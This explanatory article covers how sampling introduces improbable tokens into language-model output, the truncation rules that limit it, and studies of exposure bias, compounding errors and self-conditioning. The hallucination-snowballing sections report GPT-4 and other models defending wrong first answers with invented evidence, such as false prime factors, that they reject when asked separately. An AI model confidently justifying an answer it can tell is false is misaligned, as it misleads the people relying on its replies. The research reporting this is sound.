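# How language models detect and recover from improbable tokens introduced by sampling

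## How sampling puts unlikely tokens into a text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model writes one token at a time, usually choosing each by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. Most draws produce a sensible token, but occasionally one produces a token to which the model gave almost no probability, such as a Tibetan character in the middle of a puzzle or a wrong digit in a sum. That token stays in the text and becomes part of the input from which the model computes everything that follows.

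Since 2019, researchers have tested whether a model's internal state changes after an unlikely token is sampled, whether the text that follows acknowledges the oddity, and whether that text recovers or builds on the mistake. Judging those tests requires knowing how the draw works and how much information about it is available to the model afterward.

### The generation loop

At each step the network reads all the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampler then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The sampler is ordinary code outside the network. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes it as a function that takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token.

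Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax raises the number e to each score and divides by the total, which gives the column for temperature 1 here:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
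|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The sampler lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and selects the token whose segment contains that number. At temperature 1, any number above 0.981 selects "deny", which happens about once in 52 draws. The customer then gets a refusal, although the network scored that option far below the rest.

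Before the softmax, the software divides every score by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, so in the toy case raising it from 0.5 to 2 makes the refusal roughly a hundred times more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw settles on the greedy token, the one with the highest probability. The network itself adds no randomness. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same text, weights and numerical conditions yield the same probabilities every time.

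### Cutting off the tail

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared ways of generating text with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Methods that search for the most probable text, such as always taking the greedy token, got stuck repeating themselves, and each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense. The researchers attributed this drift to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together hold more probability than they should.

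Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however absurd the token would be at that point, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give one reason why the tail of unlikely tokens also gets too much probability. The network computes all its scores from a single internal list of numbers, about 700 to 1,200 of them in the GPT-2 models they studied, which is many times smaller than the vocabulary. It therefore cannot set each token's probability independently, and some errors are unavoidable.

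The usual remedy is truncation, in which the sampler discards the least likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then draws a token. Three truncation rules are common.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06.

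A fixed k works badly at some positions. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k lets in wrong words where only one fits. Rescaling then makes those wrong words more likely than before, as Holtzman and colleagues point out. Top-p adapts to the shape of the distribution but works poorly at high temperatures. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about rainbows that ends at "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 cuts that to 34.4% and raises "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. At that temperature, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight". According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), a min-p fraction of 0.00001 cut the share of responses flagged for stray characters from 19.9% to 0.1% in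 one badly affected version of a small reasoning model.

Finlayson and colleagues proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can remove every token that could never occur at a given point in the text. Suppose a model always gives a token at least e^−δ times its true probability. The true probabilities of the possible tokens sum to 1, so the model gives them at least e^−δ in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^−δ for an impossible one. A threshold at that level therefore removes every impossible token. But if the model underestimates by as little as 5%, the threshold is about 0.05, and many good tokens fall below that. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that any threshold is a coarse tool, because when a bad token ranks above a good one, no cut-off removes the first and keeps the second.

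### How often the tail gets through

Even a small chance of sampling a tail token at each step becomes a large one over a long text. If the tail tokens together hold 0.01% of the probability at every step, the chance of avoiding them for 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of sampling at least one is therefore about 63%. Over 40,000 steps, it is about 98%.

Real tails shrink to almost nothing where the model is sure of the next token and grow where it is not, so the figure is only an illustration. It is also the chance of drawing a tail token, not the chance that the text is ruined. People have often used a similar calculation to argue that language models must fail at long texts. If each token had a 1% chance of error, only 37% of 100-token texts would be correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors cluster at a small number of key tokens and that later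 text regularly corrects earlier text. This is a fair objection to the argument about failure, but it doesn't change the 63% chance of drawing a tail token. A long enough text will contain tail tokens, and how much harm they do depends on what the model does afterwards, which can't be calculated from these probabilities.

### Why a low probability is not yet an error

Any long sampled reply is very improbable as a whole. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B writes up to about 8,000 tokens, the mean probability of the top-ranked complete reply is 5.86 × 10^−13. This number is so small because it is the product of thousands of ordinary token probabilities. A sampled reply of that length will therefore almost never match the top-ranked one in full. Sampling normally departs from the greedy (most probable) token, so a departure does not by itself indicate a mistake.

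Two quantities help to pick out the departures that matter. Surprisal, S, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that appeared:

S = −ln p

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy, H, is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could have appeared, each weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Surprisal belongs to one token and entropy to the whole distribution before the draw.

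If a story is about to name a new character and 1,000 names are equally likely, whichever name the sampler draws has a probability of 0.001 and a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The entropy is also 6.9 nats, and the result isn't odd, because some name had to come up and all of them were equally improbable. If instead one token has probability 0.999 and a single rival has 0.001, drawing the rival also gives a surprisal of 6.9 nats, but the entropy is only about 0.008 nats. The rival is very strange in that position, even though it is no less probable than the name was.

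The two cases differ in excess surprise, S − H, which is zero for the name and 6.9 for the rival. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) also divides this difference by the entropy, and the result, (S − H)/H, is zero for the name and roughly 870 for the rival. Tokens sampled at temperature 1 without truncation have an excess surprise of zero on average, because entropy is the expected surprise. A lower temperature or a truncation rule brings the average below zero if S and H are computed from the original distribution.

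*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) collected the low-probability tokens that appear most often when models reason. Many were words like "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which could be swapped for one another without changing the argument. Others expressed doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". A filter based only on probability would catch both groups, though neither kind of word is necessarily a mistake. High excess surprise is a better warning sign, but it is not conclusive, because an unexpected word can be right and the statement a model is most likely to write can be false.

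### What a later position can read

*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the software samples a token, discards the distribution and passes only the token to the model. The model also doesn't receive the random number, the temperature or the list of rejected candidates. Unless someone adds this information to the text, the model has no record that the sampled token had a probability of 0.001 or that another candidate had 0.999.

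Later positions can access earlier computation through attention. In each layer of the network, every position produces a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. A later position produces a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and averages the earlier values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The software stores keys and values in the key–value cache to avoid recomputing them. The final probability distribution never enters the cache, because the last layer produces a position's key and value before it outputs the probabilities, but the cache holds intermediate results from the layers in which the prediction was taking shape.

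To detect an unlikely token, the model must therefore recompute how unlikely it was. It can first do this when it processes the token as input, by comparing it with the earlier text and with cached traces of what the preceding position was predicting. Whether models learn to make this comparison is an empirical question, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did find an internal representation that tracks how unlikely the latest token was.

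A model's reconstruction of the distribution a token was drawn from may well lose some information. Zhuang and colleagues tested a method that feeds the model a blend of the drawn token and the other candidates, instead of the drawn token alone. Across four models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points without retraining. This suggests that the discarded distribution carried information the models could use. The gain is modest, though, and on two of the benchmarks the method had an extra setting to tune that the standard procedure lacked.

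The cache does not record who chose a token. If a researcher inserts a token that the sampler might have drawn after the same text, the network receives identical input and computes the same probabilities for what comes next. Researchers can therefore insert an improbable token instead of waiting for the sampler to draw one, which matters for nearly every experiment on the subject. The insertion is a less accurate substitute for sampling when the researcher inserts something that sampling would practically never have produced, or a whole passage in another style. The model is then no longer continuing on-policy text, meaning text it generated itself in the present context, and it may respond to the foreign style as well as to the mistake.

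### Four origins of a wrong token

In a chance draw, the case described so far, the model gives most of the probability to better tokens, but the sampler picks an unlikely one. Excess surprise is high, and the greedy token would often have been fine.

A wrong token can also be the model's top choice. The model may have learned a falsehood, made a calculation error, or fallen into one of the loops that Holtzman and colleagues observed. Surprisal is low in these cases, so a signal based on it would miss the error, however serious. To detect the error, the model needs other evidence, such as an inconsistency in a later step.

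Software faults are rarer and can garble any part of the process. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsensical word sequences. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced this to the token-selection step, where code returned incorrect results on certain graphics-chip configurations. In August and September 2025, a misconfigured server caused errors during token generation in several of Anthropic's Claude models, and a separate compiler bug affected the top-k step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). Such a fault can corrupt the probabilities themselves, and then the logged surprisal is wrong too. Even without a fault, scores shift slightly depending on which other requests share the machine, but Hydari and Iqbal note that this changes the greedy token only when two candidates are nearly tied. The replacement is then about as probable as the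 token it displaced.

Finally, an unlikely token may come from a prefill, which is text that a user, developer or experimenter places at the start of the model's reply or inside it. Prefilled tokens can have any surprisal.

### Registering, reporting and repairing

Suppose a model is writing a story about Anna, and the sampler draws "Peter" where only "Anna" made sense. Three things might happen next, and a test for one does not test for the others.

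The model registers the odd token if the token changes some internal state. Researchers look for this change in the network's activations or in its output, where the probabilities for the next token may spread out. The model reports the token if its text indicates that something is wrong, either unprompted ("sorry, I meant Anna") or in answer to a question. It repairs the error if the story goes back to Anna, with or without an apology. It can also build on the token by giving Anna a brother called Peter. Building on an odd token is harmless in fiction but would ruin a proof.

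A model can show one of these abilities without another. It can repair the story by carrying on with Anna and never report the error, or announce a mistake and then repeat it. Registering and reporting can also rely on different mechanisms, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found in Llama-3.1-70B when they compared the internal surprise signal with the model's stated answer on whether its reply contained a prefill.

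## Language models given corrupted beginnings

A language model usually learns from text that people wrote. At each position in a document, the model receives the preceding words, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the trained model generates text, it continues from its own output, including any unlikely tokens the sampler has drawn. Exposure bias is the worry that a model trained only on correct text will continue badly after its own mistakes, so that each mistake makes the next more likely and the text gets steadily worse.

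Researchers tried to fix this problem through training before they measured how large it was. To measure it, they gave a model a good or bad beginning, called a prefix, and scored what it wrote next.

### Scheduled sampling

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues worked with recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary of the text from one step to the next. They warned that an early mistake could put the network in a state it had never encountered in training. To address this, they mixed the model's own tokens into the training text. Before each prediction, the software randomly chooses whether to give the network the true previous token or one the model generated. True tokens are more likely to be chosen at first, because an untrained model's output is almost random, and the probability of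 choosing generated ones increases as training goes on.

On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Training only on the model's own tokens cut it to 11.2. In a control experiment, Bengio and colleagues mixed in words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and the score was 29.2, also above the baseline. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from noisy training in general rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

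Scheduled sampling also had a practical drawback noted in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019), which is that the software has to generate tokens one after another during training. Its benefit did not always carry over to other tasks. *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that in tests on news text, it scored 12.1 on a similar overlap measure, against 15.4 for plain teacher forcing.

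Schmidt (2019) argued in *Generalization in Generation* that exposure bias was a matter of generalization, meaning how well a model handles text unlike its training data, and that nobody had separated the two. Xu and colleagues had tried to measure exposure bias by having models complete real sentences. The completions got worse as the models were given more of each sentence, especially for sentences outside the training data. But the given part was always real text, so the models never had to continue from their own errors.

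### Shuffled and random prefixes

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model's own errors damage what it writes next. If so, replacing the model's prefix with real text should improve the continuation, and the improvement should grow with the length of the prefix. They trained a 16-layer Transformer-XL, an early relative of today's models, on about 50 million words of Wikipedia, along with a smaller recurrent network. For the main tests they sampled from the full distribution, because truncating it would have removed improbable tokens from the model's prefixes and might have hidden the problem.

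He et al. first read samples of a model's continuations of four kinds of prefix, each 100 words or slightly longer: real Wikipedia text, text the model had sampled, real text with its words shuffled, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own text. After a shuffled passage about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, the model produced readable sentences about an air force wing in 1942. Even after random words, its output had basic sentence structure.

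Their first measure, EB-M, covers quality and diversity. The model received 20 words from the start of an article and then a prefix of 20 to 100 words, and He and colleagues scored the next 20 words it wrote:

EB-M = score after a real prefix / score after the model's own prefix

A value of 1.10 would mean that real text improved the score by 10%. The quality scores were BLEU and two similar overlap measures. The diversity scores were backward BLEU, which measures how much of the phrasing in real text appears in the samples, and the entropy of short word sequences.

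The second measure, EB-C, covers consistency with the prefix. It compares the model's probabilities for a single next word with the true ones:

EB-C = distance from the truth after the model's own prefix / distance after a real prefix

Nobody knows the true probabilities for Wikipedia text, so He and colleagues used a 16-layer model's probabilities instead and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from it. They then recomputed both ratios with shuffled real text in place of the model's own prefix.

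| Measure | Prefix length | Model's own prefix | Shuffled prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M (BLEU) | 20 words | 0.998 | 1.059 |
| EB-M (BLEU) | 100 words | 1.003 | 1.112 |
| EB-C (Jensen–Shannon distance) | 20 words | 1.019 | 1.885 |
| EB-C (Jensen–Shannon distance) | 100 words | 1.009 | 1.926 |

The model's own errors reduced its performance by at most about 1% on EB-M and 3% on EB-C, and the loss did not clearly grow with length. A slow loss of diversity is possible, though, because the backward BLEU ratio rose from 1.002 at 20 words to 1.010 at 100. Shuffling did much more damage, which shows that the measures could detect a bad prefix. Replacing 30% of the words in a real prefix with random ones lowered the BLEU score by around 10%.

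He and colleagues then let the model write past a damaged prefix before scoring its text. The longer this gap, the smaller the remaining loss, for both shuffled and partly random prefixes. They called this self-recovery and proposed that it keeps the ordinary errors of generation from accumulating.

Human raters gave similar results. For each setting, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 250 continuations from 0 to 5, with five people rating each one. They judged quality before seeing the prefix, so its errors would not influence them. Continuations of real text scored only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher on quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher on consistency. Neither gap widened as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 words.

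The bad tokens in these tests came from different sources. A prefix sampled from the model contains unlikely tokens drawn by chance, along with any falsehoods to which the model assigned high probability. The experimenters created the shuffled and random prefixes, which are far worse than anything sampling would normally produce. None of the tests isolates a single improbable token.

He and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to doubt exposure bias. In a simple example, a language has two letters, A and B, that are equally likely at every position. A faulty model starts with A 90% of the time. After A it again gives A a probability of 0.9, and after B it correctly gives both letters 0.5. Its error is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Real text starts with A half the time, so the average error is 0.2, but on the model's own text it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. EB-C is therefore 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8.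 A model gets such a value only if it is worst at continuing the beginnings it produces most often. Training makes this unlikely, because those beginnings are normally common in the training data, so the model has had the most training in continuing them.

The measures have a weakness, which He and colleagues acknowledged. A model that ignores all earlier words and draws each one independently would pass easily, since no prefix can harm it. Some of the recovery they saw may therefore reflect how little the model relied on distant text. In a small translation test, they forced a German-to-English system to begin its translation with three random words, and it still often translated most of the sentence correctly. But the system could refer back to the intact German original, whereas a model writing an open-ended story has no such source.

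### Evidence that errors accumulate

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They used a result from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. If the learner's average error per step is ε in situations the expert would have reached, its total loss over T steps on its own lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower bound applies if a mistake has no effect on later steps, and the upper bound applies if a single mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, up to T of them. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bounds are 1 and 1,000.

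Arora and colleagues tested where a real model falls between these bounds, using a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters as the learner. A GPT-2 model with further training on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. The learner continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, to a maximum of 512 tokens, and the researchers compared the two models' probabilities along the way. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length, much as the upper bound does. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, reflected little of this growth because it is computed on real text. It correlated almost perfectly with the error on real prefixes but only at 0.40 with the average loss on prefixes the model had generated.

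The amount of accumulated error depended heavily on how tokens were chosen. Always taking the greedy token produced 61% more error than the model would have made without accumulation, compared with 39% more for sampling at temperature 1 and 25% more at temperature 1.2. Sampling at temperature 1.2 therefore had the least accumulation, even though it drew unlikely tokens most often. Greedy generation tended to fall into loops of the model's own top choices, in one case repeating the same sentence about a naval blockade. *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) describes this kind of degeneration as self-reinforcing.

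Arora and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the next token from the text so far. An absurd sampled token counts against the model only if it worsens later predictions, so the result does not show that unlikely tokens are harmless.

The two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest. An excess error of 39% means that the error on the model's own text is 1.39 times the error on real text, and EB-C measures nearly the same ratio. He and colleagues found ratios of at most 1.03, but their prefixes stopped at 100 words. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which would put it at about 8% after 100 tokens. Some of the remaining difference may come from the distance measures, because Arora and colleagues used one that has no upper limit and becomes very large where the model gives almost no probability to a token that has high probability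 under the expert.

Another concern is that the study's stand-in expert was trained on real Wikipedia articles, so its probabilities may be unreliable in the middle of a loop or a confused passage, where the measured error matters most. The study gives good evidence that small models degraded over several hundred tokens, especially with greedy generation, but weaker evidence of exactly how fast.

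### The compounding-error argument

The best-known form of the worry is a short calculation by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

For e = 0.001, the chance of a text without errors is 37% at n = 1,000 tokens and below 1% at 5,000. Halving e only doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success. To write 40,000 tokens without an error half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 1 in 58,000. LeCun concluded that models that write token by token are "doomed", and he repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

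Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. The dispute is over the two assumptions behind it, that errors are independent and that the text can never recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

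Independence matters because errors might be concentrated in certain texts. Suppose a model never makes a mistake in 90% of texts and has an error rate of 0.01 per token in the other 10%. The average rate is still 0.001, but about 90% of 1,000-token texts are free of errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The longer a text goes without an error, the more likely it is to be one in which the model makes no mistakes, so the risk of an error at the next token falls.

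Concentrating the errors at a few key tokens in every text does not have this effect. If ten tokens out of 1,000 each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the rest have none, the chance of a text with no errors is 0.9^10, or 35%. The key-token argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay* therefore helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text.

The assumption of no return matters more. Suppose that at each token the text is either on course or off course. It leaves the course with probability e and returns with probability r. In the long run, as many tokens must leave as return, so if x is the share of tokens that are off course,

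(1 − x)e = xr, which gives x = e / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, the share is 2%, and each departure lasts 1/r = 20 tokens on average. LeCun's formula is the special case where r = 0.

| Return rate r | Average time off course | Chance of being off course at token 1,000 | Long-run share off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permanent | 63% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 tokens | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 9% | 9% |
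| 0.05 | 20 tokens | 2% | 2% |

Even slow recovery from errors keeps failure from becoming certain as the text gets longer. But it does not change the chance that the text contains no errors, which is still 37% after 1,000 tokens. A reader may not care about one odd sentence in a long story, but one wrong character may keep a program from running until someone fixes it.

A constant r is also a simplification. He and colleagues measured a shrinking loss after a damaged prefix, which suggests that small models did return to fluent text. The loops in Arora and colleagues' samples suggest that r can be close to zero once a model starts repeating itself. Training can also change r. For example, SequenceMatch, a later method, teaches a model to delete what it has just written.

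### Fluent text and correct answers

The value of r depends mainly on what counts as being on course. He et al. scored phrasing, variety and fit with the prefix, and they asked raters whether a passage was grammatical, informative and logical, but they did not check whether it was true. In one sample, the model continued its own prefix fluently but described Headlam as chief flying instructor at "Moth City". Similarly, a model that gets a digit wrong in a calculation can write perfect English from the next word on and still give the wrong answer, so it would count as having recovered immediately if judged on fluency, but not if judged on correctness. Experiments on snowballing, in which a model goes on to defend a wrong first answer, test correctness directly.

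These measurements are now dated. He and colleagues published the final version of their study in November 2021, and both groups tested models that are very small by today's standards and learned only by predicting existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes whole replies and the software adjusts its weights according to how good the replies are. The model's own mistakes are then part of its training, so the original premise of exposure bias no longer fully applies. Miranda, writing in May 2026, proposes measuring the return rate in current systems, particularly those that use a separate program to check the model's output, and testing whether a formula that allows for recovery fits their results better than (1 − e)^n.

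## Wrong first answers that the rest of the reply defends

A language model can open a reply with a wrong "yes" or "no" and then justify it fluently and confidently with more false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) called this pattern hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Hallucination is the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. They ran their main tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April and May 2023 and later added LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta.

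### Three sets of questions

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so defending a wrong answer requires a predictable kind of false evidence that is easy to check.

- **Primes.** The model has to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All the numbers are, so a model that says no has to invent factors.
- **Senators.** The question is whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college. No such senator existed, so a model that says yes has to name someone who doesn't fit.
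- **Flights.** The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether some series of them connects two of the cities. None does, so a "yes" leads to a route with a flight that isn't on the list.

The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. When a model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer. Zhang and colleagues then started a new session and asked the same model about the false claim in its justification.

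| Model | Wrong on primes | Wrong on senators | Wrong on flights | False claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 94% |

The last column averages results that vary widely across the three sets. GPT-3.5 recognised its error for 97% of the flights it invented but only 37% of the false factors it gave. Where a model failed to recognise its claim as false, it may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, and the researchers did not count those cases as snowballing.

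One weakness of the second step is that every claim was false, so a model that generally tends to answer "no" would score well. That tendency cannot explain the flight results, because there the models had wrongly answered "yes" to the original question. It is a more serious concern for GPT-4 on primes, where "no" was both the wrong first answer and the right answer to the follow-up. Asking about a matching set of true claims, such as whether 13 divides 9,763 (it does), would have helped.

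### One reply, piece by piece

One of the questions was whether 9791 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it was not. The table splits GPT-4's reply into pieces, some of them several tokens long.

| GPT-4's text | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| "No" | This is the wrong answer. |
| "9791 is not a prime number." | The sentence restates the answer. |
| "It can be factored into" | The text now needs two factors, and there are none. |
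| "13" | 9,791 / 13 is about 753.15, so no whole number can complete the product. |
| "× 751" | The product is 9,763, which is 28 too small. |

Each later piece follows naturally from the "No". Once the text reaches "factored into", any pair of factors that would support the answer is false. The model can still stop and withdraw the answer, but Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do that in only a limited number of cases. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that neither 13 nor 751 divides 9791.

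GPT-4 did not report or correct the error, although it could reject the supporting claim when asked. The experiment cannot show whether the network detected the mistake internally, because the researchers saw only the text.

### Two proposed causes

The first proposed cause is that the problem takes more steps than the model can do before writing its first token. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed number of rounds of computation per token. Tracing a route through a list of flights takes a chain of steps that each depend on the last. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under standard conjectures, a transformer cannot solve large enough problems of this kind in a single generation step, so a model that has to answer immediately will sometimes be wrong.

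The theory explains why answering first is risky, but not the error rates. It applies only to large inputs, and there are 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a big network to memorise. The senator questions mainly test recall of facts, and GPT-4 got 87% of the questions wrong.

The second is pressure to stay consistent. Once "No" is in the text, a coherent explanation has to support it. Zhang and colleagues add that people remove false starts before they publish, so the training data has few examples of writers retracting a wrong answer. They see snowballing as a likely result of exposure bias.

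The evidence for consistency is indirect. The researchers compared what a model wrote in its reply with what it said in a new session, but they did not replace the first word to see whether the explanation changed. The "No" and the false factors could both come from a leaning already present in the network. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that such leanings exist, because its experiments recovered a model's final answer from the network's internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), pushing the activations toward the other answer changed the outcome in over half of cases. Some models pushed toward a wrong answer then made up false premises to support it. So a model can argue for an answer it hasn't written yet, and the first token may result from the model's commitment to an answer as well as cause it.

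### Temperature, beam search and reasoning first

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to break the pattern. The table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over the three sets.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.1% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 58.5% | 82.5% | 70.7% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 58.5% | 81.7% | 67.3% |
| Beam search | not tested | not tested | 66.7% |
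| "Let's think step by step" | 9.4% | 3.9% | 66.9% |

Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Beam search cut LLaMA's errors on primes from 49.6% to 35.2% but raised them on senators from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the average stayed the same. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, ten in this test, and extends the most probable ones, so a text that starts with the right answer could in principle become more probable than one that starts wrong and then needs an implausible explanation.

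Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced wrong answers from the two OpenAI models. GPT-4's fell from 1,251 out of 1,500 to 58. In 55 of those 58 cases, GPT-4 could still recognise its claim as false when checking it separately, so errors inside the reasoning snowballed too. In one reply, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the one that did not exist.

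The gain also depended on the questions being simple. When the researchers combined three numbers, three states or three routes in one question, GPT-3.5 got 60% wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong, even with the step-by-step prompt. They read the replies and found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

In a March 2024 rerun of the original questions without step-by-step prompting, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 89% and GPT-4 had one of 76%. A later benchmark, *HALoGEN* (2025), reuses the senator and flight questions and tells the model to say yes or no first, so the prompt itself requires the early commitment.

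### The wrong token was usually the likely one

The main runs used greedy decoding, so the wrong first token was always the model's top choice. If "Yes" and "No" shared nearly all the probability, the chosen token had at least about half of it, which gives an unremarkable surprisal of at most about 0.69 nats. Results also changed little across temperatures, which suggests that the wrong answers were not mostly near-ties that random sampling would often reverse. Top-k, top-p and min-p truncation would not have prevented these errors either, because they all keep the top-ranked token.

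The study is therefore good evidence that one error can lead to others, but it doesn't test what happens when sampling picks an improbable answer. If a sampler picks "No" when the model gave "Yes" 99% of the probability, the text contradicts the answer the model favored. That might make a correction more likely than in Zhang and colleagues' cases, where the text matched the answer the model favored.

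### Wrong answers in a long history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, directly changed the errors in a model's history. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a whole-number value from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its value to a running total. If the first three words were "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct answers would be 88, 57 and −7.

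An answer counts as correct for its turn if it adds the right value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Any decline in accuracy therefore has to come from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

When answering directly, all but the two smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the chance of an error-free run dropped faster than it would have with a constant error rate.

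That fall could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any loss since the first turn must come from length. Bigger models did better on this error-free test, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. But even in the largest models, accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

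Their explanation is close to the consistency argument. Models learn to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. In the prime-number case, though, GPT-4 had a specific false answer to support, whereas a wrong total of 57 doesn't require a mistake on the next word. The history seems to act more like a set of worked examples, from which the model picks up a pattern of wrong answers.

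Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this task. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, which they learned to do through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over plausible continuation, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

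Other remedies did less:

- Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not stop self-conditioning in Gemma3 models.
- Telling models to recheck the total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled up its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.
- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably. It suits this task because the latest total is all the model needs from the past.

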